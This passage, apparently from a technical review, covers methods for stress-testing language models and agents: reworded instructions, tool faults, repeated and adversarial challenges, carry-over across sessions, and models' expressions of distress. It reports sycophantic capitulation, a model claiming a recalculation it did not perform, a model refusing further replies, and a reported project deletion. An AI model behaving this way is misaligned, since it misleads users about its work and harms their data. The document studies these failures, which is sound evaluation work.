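Saxena and colleagues did not select questions in this way, and in their results the drop in accuracy seems most misleading when the damage is mild. At low severity on MMBench, 1.8% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.1% from wrong to right. In total, 2.9% of answers changed in correctness, but accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, about a quarter as much. At high severity the figures were 6.3% and 1.8%, so 8.1% of answers changed and accuracy fell by 4.5 points, more than half as much. Some of the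 changes at low severity may be ordinary run-to-run variation, because the calculation does not subtract the changes in a matched control.

When a wrong answer becomes right under stress, the model has not necessarily performed better. Sui and colleagues found that gains on originally wrong answers and losses on originally right ones both grew with severity, and that the losses were larger. They interpret the gains as instability, which is plausible for multiple-choice questions because a model that can barely see the image will sometimes guess correctly.

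### Rewording and tool faults in ReliabilityBench

*ReliabilityBench* applies severity levels to agents. It describes an agent's reliability as a surface R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of repetitions, ε is the strength of the rewording and λ is the intensity of the tool faults. The value at each point is the average pass^k.

| Level | Rewording (ε) | Tool faults (λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original instructions | None |
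| 0.1 | Synonyms, other date formats, constraints in a different order | 5–10% of tool calls (not run) |
| 0.2 | Also irrelevant details, corrections in mid-task and paraphrases | 15–20% of tool calls |
| 0.3 | Heavier combinations (not run) | 25–30% of tool calls (not run) |

The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. It used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each in two agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and a Reflexion agent also reflects on its failures before trying again. A program checked only the final state, for example whether the cheapest flight had a confirmed booking in the right name, so an agent could reach it by any sequence of steps. With two runs in each setting, there were 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested types of fault separately, for a total of 1,280.

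Rewording the instructions had the clearest effect. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original instructions to 88.1% (141 of 160) at level 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models did worse, but they worked on the same 20 tasks, so the size of the drop might be quite different with other tasks. GPT-4o was no more reliable than Gemini, although it cost 82 times as much to run.

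The comparison of fault types is much weaker. The success rate was 98.75% with timeouts only, 97.5% with incomplete responses only, 93.75% with rate limits only (the tool refuses because of too many requests) and 96.25% with a mixture. The paper concludes that rate limits do the most damage, 2.5 points more than the mixture, but each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap is only two runs. The paper's evidence that the simpler ReAct design holds up better is also weak. At the strongest rewording, ReAct succeeded in 72 of 80 runs and Reflexion in 69. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a larger difference that could still be due to chance.

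The overall effect of faults is unclear because the paper appears to report the same numbers twice. It reports that ReAct loses 7.5 points and Reflexion loses 10 when the fault level rises from 0 to 0.2. Its table for rewording shows the same losses, with ReAct falling from 97.5% to 90.0% and Reflexion from 96.3% to 86.3%. Either this is a coincidence or one set of figures is mislabelled. The claim that agents degrade faster under faults than under rewording therefore has little support.

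Without faults, ReAct agents succeeded on 87.5% of individual travel runs, but both runs succeeded in only 75% of pairs. The share of pairs containing a failure (25%) is twice the share of runs that failed (12.5%), so every failed run was paired with a successful one. The online shopping figures are identical, and the customer support figures (91.7% and 83.3%) follow the same pattern. On this small sample, the errors therefore look random rather than fixed.

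Two runs support few further conclusions, and the paper acknowledges that four or eight runs would show a steeper decline. It also claims that success on a single run overstates reliability by 20–40%, but the largest gap it reports between the single-run rate and pass^2 is 12.5 points.

The steps of the two scales are not comparable either. The rewording changes in kind as well as strength from one level to the next, so a drop at level 0.2 could come from the irrelevant details, the paraphrases or the corrections. The faults also change in kind. At level 0.1 they are timeouts, delays and empty responses, while level 0.2 adds rate limits, incomplete or outdated data and changed data formats. According to the paper's classification, a retry cannot fix outdated data or changed formats, which make up 30% of the faults at that level. If a fault makes the task impossible, the best an agent can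 do is stop and report it, but the program that checks the final state would count this as a failure.

Both models are also old (the cost figures date from December 2024), so the results cannot show how current agents would respond to the same stresses. A repeat with newer models could improve the experiment by giving each type of rewording and each type of fault its own scale, and by using many more than 20 tasks. With five tasks in each area, one awkward travel booking accounts for a fifth of the travel result.

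## Challenging the same decision repeatedly

Many models change their answer when a claimant replies "Are you sure?", even though the reply doesn't change the information the system has about the claim. A blurred scan, by contrast, reduces that information.

The usual test comes from the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, in which Laban and colleagues asked ten models questions, disputed each answer once and asked again. None of the five wordings they used to dispute an answer named a different one. According to *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade or label texts, accuracy fell by 5–25% after a single "Are you sure?". Huang and Zhang point out in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) that the experiment had no control in which the question was repeated without pressure, so some of the drop may have come from asking twice.

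### The procedure

A tester can extend the method to repeated challenges as follows:

1. Obtain a decision in a fresh context and store the whole reply.
2. Add a challenge that contains no new evidence, and ask for the decision again in a fixed format.
3. Record whether the decision has changed, whatever happens to the tone of the reply.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a number of turns chosen in advance.
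5. Run a matched control with the same first reply and the same requests to answer again, but without the challenges.

Huang and Zhang used this kind of control for a single challenge. They replayed a stored question and answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. The control replays left out that line, and they subtracted the control flip rate from the challenged flip rate. Both rates count changes from the same stored answer, so the subtraction avoids the distortion in the excess flip rate, which compares separate runs.

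A control condition with no challenges can matter a great deal. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers when nobody had challenged them.

### First flips and final flips

The turn of first flip is the first turn at which the decision differs from the original. The final-turn flip rate is the share of cases whose decision at the last turn differs from the original. Suppose the claims system refuses a claim, and its decisions after five challenges are refuse, pay, refuse, refuse, refuse. The turn of first flip is 2, but the case does not count towards the final-turn flip rate. The final decision matters more if a person acts only on the last reply, but the first flip matters more if the system can send money itself, because it would already have paid the claimant at turn 2.

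The average turn at which decisions first flip can mislead because it leaves out cases that never flip. By this average, a system that flipped on two cases out of 100, both at turn 1, would appear less stable than one that flipped on 60 cases around turn 5. A better measure is the share of cases that have not yet flipped after each turn.

This curve also distinguishes between systems with the same final-turn flip rate. Suppose one system flips on 40% of cases at turn 1 and on none afterwards. In another, each case that hasn't flipped yet has a 5% chance of flipping at every turn. If neither system ever flips back, both have a final-turn flip rate of about 40% after ten turns, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. After twenty turns, the first is still at 40%, while the second has reached 64%.

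A tester can also count how often a model's stance changes from one reply to the next. Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025), in *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, asked three models 15 questions in a row about each of 1,180 contested topics, and had another model label the stance of every reply. GPT-4o mini changed its stance about nine times of a possible 14, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about twice. These counts are hard to interpret as instability, because the questions approached each topic from different sides and the topics had no agreed answers. For example, a reply that lists the risks of coffee does not contradict an earlier one that lists its benefits.

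### What ten challenges add

*Jagged Judges*, a paper from Meta, tested nine models on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was safe, whether a text was toxic, or whether a machine had written it. Half the tasks offered two labels. The other half used a scale from 1 to 5, where only a change of at least two points counted as a flip.

The researchers repeated each type of challenge for ten turns. The mildest only expressed doubt. A second gave an argument for the opposite verdict, a third attributed such an argument to an expert, and a fourth presented three arguments as the views of three independent reviewers. A fifth mixed these four in random order. In the sixth, a second model acted as a persuader, reading the conversation so far and writing a new challenge each turn. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that differed from the original.

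| Challenge | Two labels, turn 1 | Two labels, turn 10 | Five-point scale, turn 1 | Five-point scale, turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Claimed expert | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Claimed consensus | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Random mixture | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

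The first row shows best why a challenge should be repeated. On the five-point scale, verdicts were almost perfectly stable after one expression of doubt, but the flip rate was 12.3% after ten. Most of this increase must have come at the second turn, because *Jagged Judges* reports that the effect of the first three types of challenge barely grew after that. The effect of claimed consensus levelled off at around turn 4, while the persuader kept changing verdicts until the end. A tester who uses a fixed script can therefore probably stop after four or five turns, but a plateau under a script does not show that a system would keep its verdicts against someone who adapts.

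Claimed consensus had the largest effect of the scripted challenges. This could be because the models yield to a majority, or because this challenge contained three arguments while the others had at most one. Attributing an argument to an expert raised the flip rate by only about two points with two labels, so the number of arguments may matter more than who supposedly held the view. Presenting three arguments without mentioning any reviewers would separate the two explanations.

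The paper reports that verdicts change 25–71% of the time under fixed challenges and 62–91% with a persuader. These ranges show how the average over the nine models varies by task, so individual models may fall outside them. The first range covers only claimed consensus with two labels. Across all tasks and all four basic challenges, the range is 2–71%. The second range is higher than the figures in the table because the researchers tried three persuaders on each item and counted a flip if any of them succeeded.

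They also selected difficult items for most of the tasks. Claimed consensus flipped 29.0% of verdicts on the difficult items, compared with 16.3% on a random sample from one safety dataset. The persuaders succeeded about 70% of the time on both. As a baseline, they used repeated and slightly altered runs, which changed 2–9% of verdicts depending on the model. These runs are not a matched control, because neutrally asking the model to answer again ten times in one conversation might also change some verdicts.

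### Corrections and capitulations

A correction is a flip from a wrong decision to a right one, and a capitulation is a flip from a right decision to a wrong one. A single flip rate counts both. Suppose three systems each decide 100 cases with two possible answers, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. After a challenge, each system flips on 30 cases.

| | System D | System E | System F |
|---|---|---|---|
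| Flip rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Corrections, out of 40 wrong decisions | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Capitulations, out of 60 right decisions | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Accuracy after the challenge | 78% | 42% | 54% |

System D mostly changes wrong decisions, so the challenge improves its accuracy by 18 points. System E mostly changes correct ones, and its accuracy falls by 18 points. System F changes 30% of its correct decisions and 30% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy falls by 6 points because more of its initial decisions were correct than wrong.

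The tester should report both the share of wrong decisions that the system corrected and the share of right decisions that it gave up. The tester should also count changes from one wrong decision to another separately.

System F also helps to interpret a result from *Jagged Judges*. In the datasets with known answers, 56–63% of flips under the scripted challenges went from right to wrong, as did 70% under the persuader. The paper concludes that the models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user, overpowers accurate reassessment. Yet 60% of System F's flips are capitulations, although it flips regardless of whether its answer was right. If its starting accuracy were 80%, capitulations would make up 80% of its flips. The result shows that the challenges lowered accuracy overall, but we need separate flip rates for right and wrong answers to tell whether a model was more inclined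 to give up right answers than wrong ones.

Huang and Zhang found real counterparts of D and E. They described a short program that repeatedly updates two numbers, and asked six models whether the first number would be above or below a threshold after a given number of rounds. When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned its right answers more often, by 17 points. Both figures are net of the control, and they give equal weight to problems that the model usually gets right and problems that it usually gets wrong, so that a model cannot appear to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones merely by returning to its usual answer.

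Sonnet 4.6 generally redid the calculation. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% in the control to 70–91% under most of the polite challenges, and at least 85% of those replies ended with the right answer. When Haiku 4.5 showed no working, it reversed its answer in 98% of replies to the confident user. In one example, it had correctly answered that the number was below 93.5. After the challenge, it announced a careful recalculation, showed none, and gave the value as 94, when the true value was 87. A model's statement that it has checked its work is therefore not reliable evidence that it did.

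Huang and Zhang asked Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 questions about morality, which have no agreed answers, and then told them "I don't think your answer is right." This moved Sonnet's answers by 15 points and Haiku's by 22. From those flip rates alone, a reader might conclude that the two models responded to disagreement in much the same way.

### What accuracy and consistency do not predict

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to stability. The study used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The researchers first had each model write arguments of one to ten sentences for the wrong options. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If its answer was correct, the researchers showed it one of these arguments, without saying who had written it, and asked again.

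| Model | Questions eligible for a challenge | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83% | 17.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 97.3% |

A question was eligible if the model answered it correctly and had agreed to write at least one argument against the answer, so the middle column is a rough guide to accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-35B differ by three points in that column, but the Llama model abandoned its correct answers more than four times as often. Model size explains the differences within the Qwen family but not those between families.

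When Nikeghbal and colleagues exchanged arguments between models, flip rates depended mainly on which model was challenged. That accounted for 77% of the variance, compared with 12% for which model wrote the argument. Lengthening the argument from one sentence to ten raised the flip rates of the two smaller Qwen models by about ten points and made little difference to the others. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the average flip rate by 7.1 points, and Qwen3.5-4B's by 18.7. Agents that read their own notes may therefore be more easily swayed by their own earlier mistakes than by the same mistakes from another source.

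Nikeghbal and colleagues also assembled *MaxFlip*, a set containing, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models. It raised the flip rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 45.8% to 69.4%. Some of that increase is built in, because they selected the arguments by their success against the same seven models. A fairer test would use models that had no part in the selection.

The study is designed to measure the effect of an argument without social pressure, but its wording may still have encouraged a change of answer, since the second prompt asks what is "then" the correct answer in light of the new reasoning. The study also has no matched control. Most of the models are small, and all ran with reasoning modes turned off. The large differences between models are more reliable than the exact rates.

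Run-to-run consistency is also a poor guide to how well a model's verdicts hold up under challenge. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 1.1% of its verdicts on identical reruns, the lowest rate of the nine models, and Grok 4.1 with reasoning changed 11.7%, the highest. But under the six kinds of challenge, Grok 4.1 with reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts on average and Opus 4.6 kept 51%. A buyer who tested only identical reruns would have chosen Opus 4.6, even though it changed its verdicts much more often when challenged.

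The reasoning setting may explain part of this reversal. Of the nine models, the three that ran with reasoning turned on kept the most verdicts under challenge. In the only direct comparison, Grok 4.1 kept fewer verdicts without reasoning (65%) than with it. This is far from proof, because the other two models with reasoning on were both Gemini models and may have been more stable for other reasons. Still, a result obtained with reasoning off may not apply to a system that runs with it on.

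### Doubt and disagreement

Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In most of the replays, the model had to judge whether someone's behaviour, described in one of 240 short accounts, was morally wrong or acceptable. Some challenges asserted the opposite verdict, with varying confidence. Others disputed the answer without stating a verdict, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a firm statement that the answer was not right. Two more were insults. The table shows how many percentage points one challenge of each kind added to the flip rate, compared with the control.

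| Model | "I'm fairly confident this was" the opposite | "I don't think your answer is right" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Under the first challenge alone, GPT-5 mini looks the least stable of these four models and Sonnet 4.6 the most stable, but under the second, Sonnet 4.6 looks much less stable than GPT-5 mini. Across ten of the models, the rankings agreed closely within each group of challenges, with an average rank correlation of 0.82 among different assertions of the opposite verdict and 0.88 among different polite disputes. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.01. The separation between the groups was smaller but still clear when the researchers repeated the test with 80 new accounts and reworded challenges.

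One possible reason is that the two kinds of challenge call for different responses. A user who states the opposite verdict gives the model an answer to adopt, while a user who only objects leaves it to decide whether there was a mistake. A model that tends to defer to stated opinions would change its verdict more often under the first kind, and one that tends to look for errors when prompted would do so more often under the second. The recalculations by Sonnet 4.6 fit this explanation. It is still a conjecture, because rejecting one of only two possible verdicts implies the other. Huang and Zhang also note that the challenges differ in how much confidence they express.

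The separation also depends on how the model has to answer. It appeared when the models replied freely and ended with a verdict. When they had to answer yes or no, the correlation between the two groups rose to 0.65, partly because pressure made the models more likely to say "no" to any question. The correlation was 0.34 when only questions on which a flip required a "yes" were counted. A tester who needs a yes-or-no format should therefore reverse half the questions, for example by asking "Was the action acceptable?" instead of "Was the action wrong?".

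The near-zero correlation is imprecise because it comes from only ten models. Huang and Zhang's interval, from −0.06 to 0.21, reflects only the choice of moral accounts, and another ten models might produce a different value. The four models in the table are still enough to show that results from one challenge cannot stand in for results from the other. *Jagged Judges* found something similar for individual items. Largely the same items flipped under a counterargument and a claimed expert (a correlation of 0.69), but the overlap between doubt and claimed consensus was much weaker (0.36).

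The user's stated confidence is a poor measure of how severe a challenge is. Haiku 4.5's flip rate rose by 36 points when the user leaned hesitantly towards the opposite verdict, but by only 14 when the user was fairly confident and 11 when the user was certain. GPT-5 mini's flip rate rose most when the user was fairly confident. Only Sonnet 5 showed a clearly larger increase with each step up in confidence. A system that keeps its verdict when the user is certain may therefore still change it when the user is hesitant.

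### Cases near the decision boundary

A model is near its decision boundary on a case when it could easily have decided the other way. Huang and Zhang measured this by asking each moral question 21 times before the challenge. If p is the share of answers that gave one of the two verdicts, closeness to the boundary is

u = 1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. They classed a case as near the boundary if at least four of the 21 answers were in the minority.

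Averaged over ten models, a fairly confident opinion raised the flip rate by 40 points more for answers near the boundary than for answers on which all 21 runs had agreed. For "I don't think your answer is right", the difference was 37 points. An overall average can hide this difference. For Sonnet 5, the confident opinion raised the flip rate by 25.5 points overall, but by 92 points on the ten cases near its boundary and by 17.5 points on the unanimous ones.

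However, unanimous cases are not safe, and they contributed about 60% of Sonnet 5's total effect because they made up most of the 240 cases. Twenty-one identical answers are also consistent with a minority answer having a probability of up to 13%, so some of these cases may be less settled than they look.

The average therefore depends on the mix of cases. Based only on the two figures for Sonnet 5, the average effect would be about 21 points if 5% of the test cases were near the boundary, and about 55 if half were. In the claims system, claimants probably dispute close decisions more often than obvious ones, so a flip rate from a random sample of claims could be far too low for the claims that people challenge. Running each claim several times beforehand allows the tester to report separate rates for close and obvious claims.

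Disagreement between models predicts flips even better than disagreement between identical runs. In *Jagged Judges*, the more the nine models disagreed on an item before any challenge, the more often its verdicts flipped under every type of challenge. The average rank correlation was 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for identical runs. On a safety dataset with two labels, claimed consensus flipped 37.0% of verdicts where the human annotators had disagreed and 26.6% where they had been unanimous. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that the share of correct answers abandoned ranged from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. Some instability therefore comes from the case, but ambiguity alone cannot explain a flip rate of 26.6% on items that people found clear.

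### When a system should change its mind

Nikeghbal and colleagues measured only capitulation and say they did not study whether a good argument could correct a wrong answer. A system that never changed a decision would therefore get a perfect score on their test, but it would be useless in an appeal. If a claimant points out that the system overlooked a page of the policy, the system should check that page and reverse the refusal if the claimant is right.

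Even doubt without an argument can be weak evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a decision is wrong after a challenge equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(challenge | wrong) / P(challenge | right).

Suppose claimants dispute 60% of wrong refusals and 20% of right ones, so a wrong refusal is three times as likely to be disputed. If 10% of refusals are wrong, a dispute raises the odds that a refusal is wrong from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. That is a good reason to recheck the refusal, but not to reverse it without checking. In a test that challenges every decision in the same words, right and wrong decisions are equally likely to be challenged, so a challenge is no evidence of a mistake. Repeating it ten times adds no evidence either, so a flip at the seventh repetition is justified only if the system has found a real mistake.

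For this reason the test needs cases with known answers and challenges whose merit the tester knows in advance. For the claims system, these could be:

| First decision | Challenge | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Doubt, or an argument that relies on a clause the policy does not contain | Keep the decision |
| Wrong | An argument that points to the overlooked page | Correct the decision |
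| Wrong | Doubt only | Check again, and correct the decision if it finds the mistake |
| Right | A new document that changes the facts | Make the decision that is now right |

The first two rows are the most important. A system that yields to everyone will do well on the second and badly on the first, and a stubborn system will do the reverse. The valid and invalid arguments should be similar in length, tone and confidence so that a system can't tell them apart by style. Someone who knows the policy should check both kinds of argument. The last row is a directional expectation test within a conversation.

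The tester should also control how much reasoning the first reply contains. Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic answers with texts of their own. A challenge increased the share of right answers abandoned by 4 to 6 percentage points when the text contained a full and correct derivation, and by 17 to 32 points when the text gave only the result. A derivation with a mistake also protected the wrong answer. Under the two challenges that stated no verdict, it reduced corrections by 29 and 41 points compared with giving only a wrong result. The protection was less consistent on new problems and with Haiku 4.5. A system that writes long justifications may therefore look more stable whether its decisions are right or wrong.

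Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were the steadiest models in these studies. On the moral questions, Opus 5 hardly changed its answers under any challenge, and Astra changed its first answer in 2 of 24,000 replays. Those questions have no agreed answers, so the result cannot distinguish well-founded confidence from stubbornness. The arithmetic problems could have separated the two, but Opus 5 solved nearly all of them in a pilot, which left too few mistakes to correct, and Huang and Zhang did not run Astra on them. Each replay also contained only one challenge, so it is unknown whether either model would hold a right decision, or give up a wrong one, after ten challenges.

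## Effects that carry over during a long session

A claimant who disputes a refusal ten times may change the decision on that claim. If the system then handles other claims in the same session, the dispute may affect those decisions too.

Earlier stress can affect a later decision in three ways. The text of the dispute may still be in the context, which the model reads again before each reply. The system may have saved a note about the dispute in a memory that supplies text to later sessions. Or the system may adjust its parameters while in use, changing the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

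A system that keeps nothing between inputs can't tire as a human claims handler does. Lee and Park (2026) point out in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* that a language model keeps nothing between calls. A chat service seems to remember because it resends the earlier conversation or maintains a separate memory. If a tester submits a claim 1,000 times in fresh contexts, nothing from the first 999 runs can influence the last. Any trend must come from chance or an outside cause, such as server load or a new model version. For an agent, though, records that an earlier run left in a database act as stored memory.

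### A test for carry-over

A tester can look for carry-over by measuring ordinary cases before and after the stress:

1. Give the system a set of ordinary claims and record its decisions.
2. Apply the stress, for example thirty angry messages about one refused claim.
3. In the same session, give the system a second set of ordinary claims, as difficult as the first.
4. Run another session in which neutral material of the same length replaces the stress.

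The second set should contain different claims from the first, because the system could otherwise copy its earlier decisions from the context. Running both sets in fresh contexts shows whether they are equally difficult, and swapping them in half the sessions cancels any remaining difference. The neutral material should match the stress in both length and number of turns, for example thirty polite messages about an approved claim.

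Suppose the tester finds these accuracies:

| Session | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| Neutral messages | 90% | 84% | −6 points |

A long conversation alone costs 6 points, and the anger costs another 6. Without the neutral session, the tester would blame the anger for all 12. In general, the effect of the stress is

(S₂ − S₁) − (N₂ − N₁),

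where S and N are the results in the stressed and neutral sessions, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. The tester should also compare the decisions claim by claim, since accuracy does not show flips that cancel out.

To measure recovery, the tester continues both sessions with neutral material and adds further sets of ordinary claims, perhaps after 5, 20 and 50 more turns. The system has recovered when the gap between the two sessions closes. If the gap remains, the tester can remove the possible causes one at a time, first by starting a new context but keeping the stored memory, then by clearing the memory, and finally by restoring the original parameters. The step that brings back the original behaviour shows where the effect was stored.

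Because decisions within one session are not independent, ten sessions with 20 claims each give better evidence than one session with 200.

### Expressions of distress after repeated rejection

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) studied how nine models write when a user rejects every answer to a task over three to eight turns. Three of the five test categories used number puzzles that have no solution, and the other two used factual questions, opinion questions and requests from real users. The rejections were neutral in most categories ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic in one.

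Each model produced 4,000 responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated the frustration in each one from 0 to 10, where 10 means an incoherent breakdown. On the eight-turn puzzles, the mean score of Google's Gemma 3 27B rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70% of its eight-turn conversations contained high frustration, defined as a score of at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. The Gemini models also showed elevated distress.

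Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a Claude model rated the responses. As a check, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini re-rate 260 of them. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.79, and 78% of the new ratings were within one point of the originals. This agreement is too weak to make small differences between models reliable, but the choice of judge is very unlikely to explain a gap between 70% and 1%.

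All five categories involve rejection, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rejection on Gemma's rise in distress from the effect of conversation length. The other models showed no such rise in conversations of the same length, so length does not generally cause distress in models. It might still do so in Gemma, and a session in which the user accepted each answer and set another puzzle would test this.

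The scores measure how the model expresses itself, not what it decides. When a puzzle has no solution, the correct response is to say so, and one of the sample responses with a score of 5 or 6 does this, calling the situation "horrible and terrible" before answering "NO SOLUTION". Another model could stay polite while inventing a wrong answer on every turn. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests mostly produced self-deprecation rather than changes in behaviour.

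In one conversation, Gemini Flash announced that it would no longer respond to messages such as "Wrong" or "Incorrect". According to a press report, Gemini deleted a user's entire project after an apparent crisis of self-worth. These examples show that distress and a harmful action can occur together, but not how often they do, or whether the distress causes the action. To find out, a tester could follow repeated rejections with ordinary claims that have known answers and compare the decisions with those from a neutral session.

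The distress seems to come mainly from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Soligo and colleagues gave several models the calm opening of a response and had them complete it. High frustration appeared in 6% of continuations by the post-trained Gemma model, 2% of those by Gemma before post-training, and 0% of those by the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models.

Adding reassuring text to every prompt helped only partly, as 10.5% of Gemma's responses still showed high frustration. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question and makes the preferred one more likely. Each of the 280 pairs had a frustrated response and a calm one that Gemma had produced with the reassuring prompts. The average share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3%. It also fell on ordinary questions,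 although all the training pairs came from number puzzles. The model did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

Training of this kind could hide distress without removing its cause, which might still affect later decisions. Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of emotion in the model's middle layers and found fewer after the training, even when the model processed highly frustrated text. This is encouraging, but the test did not measure decisions.

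The training did little to help the model recover from frustration. When researchers wrote most of an extremely frustrated response and had the trained model finish it, 38% of its continuations still showed high frustration. The original Gemma did worse, but none of the models recovered consistently. This test is harsher than the one described above because the model has to continue a distressed passage. A model that fails it might still handle the next claim normally once the user has changed the subject.

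### Measuring drift from round to round

Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, tried to measure drift directly. They start with an ethically sensitive question, such as how to resolve a dispute at work fairly, and have a language model rewrite it to add time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception or conflict of interest. In the rewritten version of the workplace question, the user has five minutes to decide, the colleague is a close friend, and the manager expects support for the friend. Each further round adds another stress to the conversation.

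After round t, a program converts the response into a list of scores, m(t), which covers toxic language, unsafe advice, refusals and visible reasoning. The drift between two rounds is the straight-line distance between their lists,

Δ(t) = ‖m(t + 1) − m(t)‖,

and the total drift is the sum of these distances over all rounds.

Distance has no direction, so an improvement adds as much to the total drift as a deterioration. The total can also be a poor measure of lasting change. If a model's toxicity score alternates between 0 and 0.2 for ten steps and its other scores stay constant, the total drift is 2.0, although the model ends where it began. If the score instead rises by 0.02 at every step, the total is only 0.2, although the model ends further from where it began. As with severity levels, a tester should therefore also compare each round with the first. After ten steps, that distance is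 0 for the alternating model and 0.2 for the other.

Another problem with the design is that the prompt becomes more stressful with every round, so a worse response in round five could be caused by the earlier rounds or by the harder prompt. Jamshidi and colleagues ran a baseline without stress and varied the order of the stresses, but they do not describe a neutral conversation of equal length. To separate the two explanations, a tester could put all five stresses into a single prompt in a fresh context. If the response is just as bad, going through the earlier rounds had no additional effect.

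Jamshidi and colleagues report that deviation grew over the rounds in all three models they tested, fastest in DeepSeek-V3 and slowest in Llama 3 8B. However, the paper's rankings of the models are not usable as evidence. The tables for this result contain symbols where the numbers should be, so readers can't check the size of the differences. The tables that do contain numbers disagree, with one giving Llama 3 8B the highest mean robustness (0.62) and GPT-4o the lowest (0.46), and another giving GPT-4o the highest (0.93) and Llama 3 8B the lowest (0.54). One of the paper's formulas for robustness also starts from the mean of the combined risk scores, so as printed it would score riskier responses as more robust.

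Even if the tables were consistent, the scores would be only a rough guide to behaviour. The program finds unsafe advice by comparing responses with 24 templates, detects refusals from a list of phrases, and measures reasoning by counting expressions such as "because" and "therefore". It would miss harmful advice in unfamiliar wording and credit a "because" followed by nonsense. Jamshidi and colleagues accept that the scores are proxies and suggest using them only to compare models. The three models are also old, so a repeat would need current models as well as better scoring. The study's useful idea for testers is to follow behaviour round by round, preferably with decisions that have known answers.

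### Supplying the system with its earlier answer

Lee and Park studied a milder kind of carry-over, in which the model is given its own earlier answer but is not put under pressure. They tested 26 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on eight everyday student dilemmas, written in Korean, that had no agreed answer. They used a structured prompt to have each model list the facts, its assumptions and the emotional signals in the situation, and then choose an action. In the version with supplied state, they inserted this whole output into the next prompt and asked for a decision again. They counted a change of action as a flip.

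Among 19 older models, the flip rate with supplied state ranged from 0.01 to 0.85. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.82, but it would have looked stable in a test that used only single prompts, because its answers to those were very similar to one another (0.972 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning).

The 0.972 describes the meaning of the whole text, but two very similar texts can end in different actions. A more informative result is that the older models chose the same action nearly every time when Lee and Park held the supplied state fixed and repeated the second prompt. So the flips were mostly not random. Reading the earlier answer consistently led the model to a different decision. Lee and Park suggest, without testing either explanation, that some models treat the earlier answer as a new problem to solve, or that their training has rewarded them for revising answers.

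In 12 newer models, supplied state had the opposite effect and reduced the average flip rate from 0.385 to 0.069. Six of them never changed their action. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 0.644 accounts for nearly 80% of the remaining average, and the other eleven models average less than 0.02.

The size of this improvement depends on the baseline. In a later comparison in the same paper, the newer models had a flip rate of 0.080 with a plain prompt, close to the 0.069 with the structured prompt and supplied state. The high rate of 0.385 occurred with the structured prompt without supplied state, so supplying the state may mostly have undone an instability that came with the structured prompt. This is uncertain because Lee and Park describe the conditions of the later comparison ambiguously. One of them has also applied for patents on parts of the method.

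A low flip rate in this kind of test may only mean that the model repeats whatever its notes contain. As with challenges, a tester therefore needs to supply both right and wrong earlier decisions and record how often the model keeps each kind.

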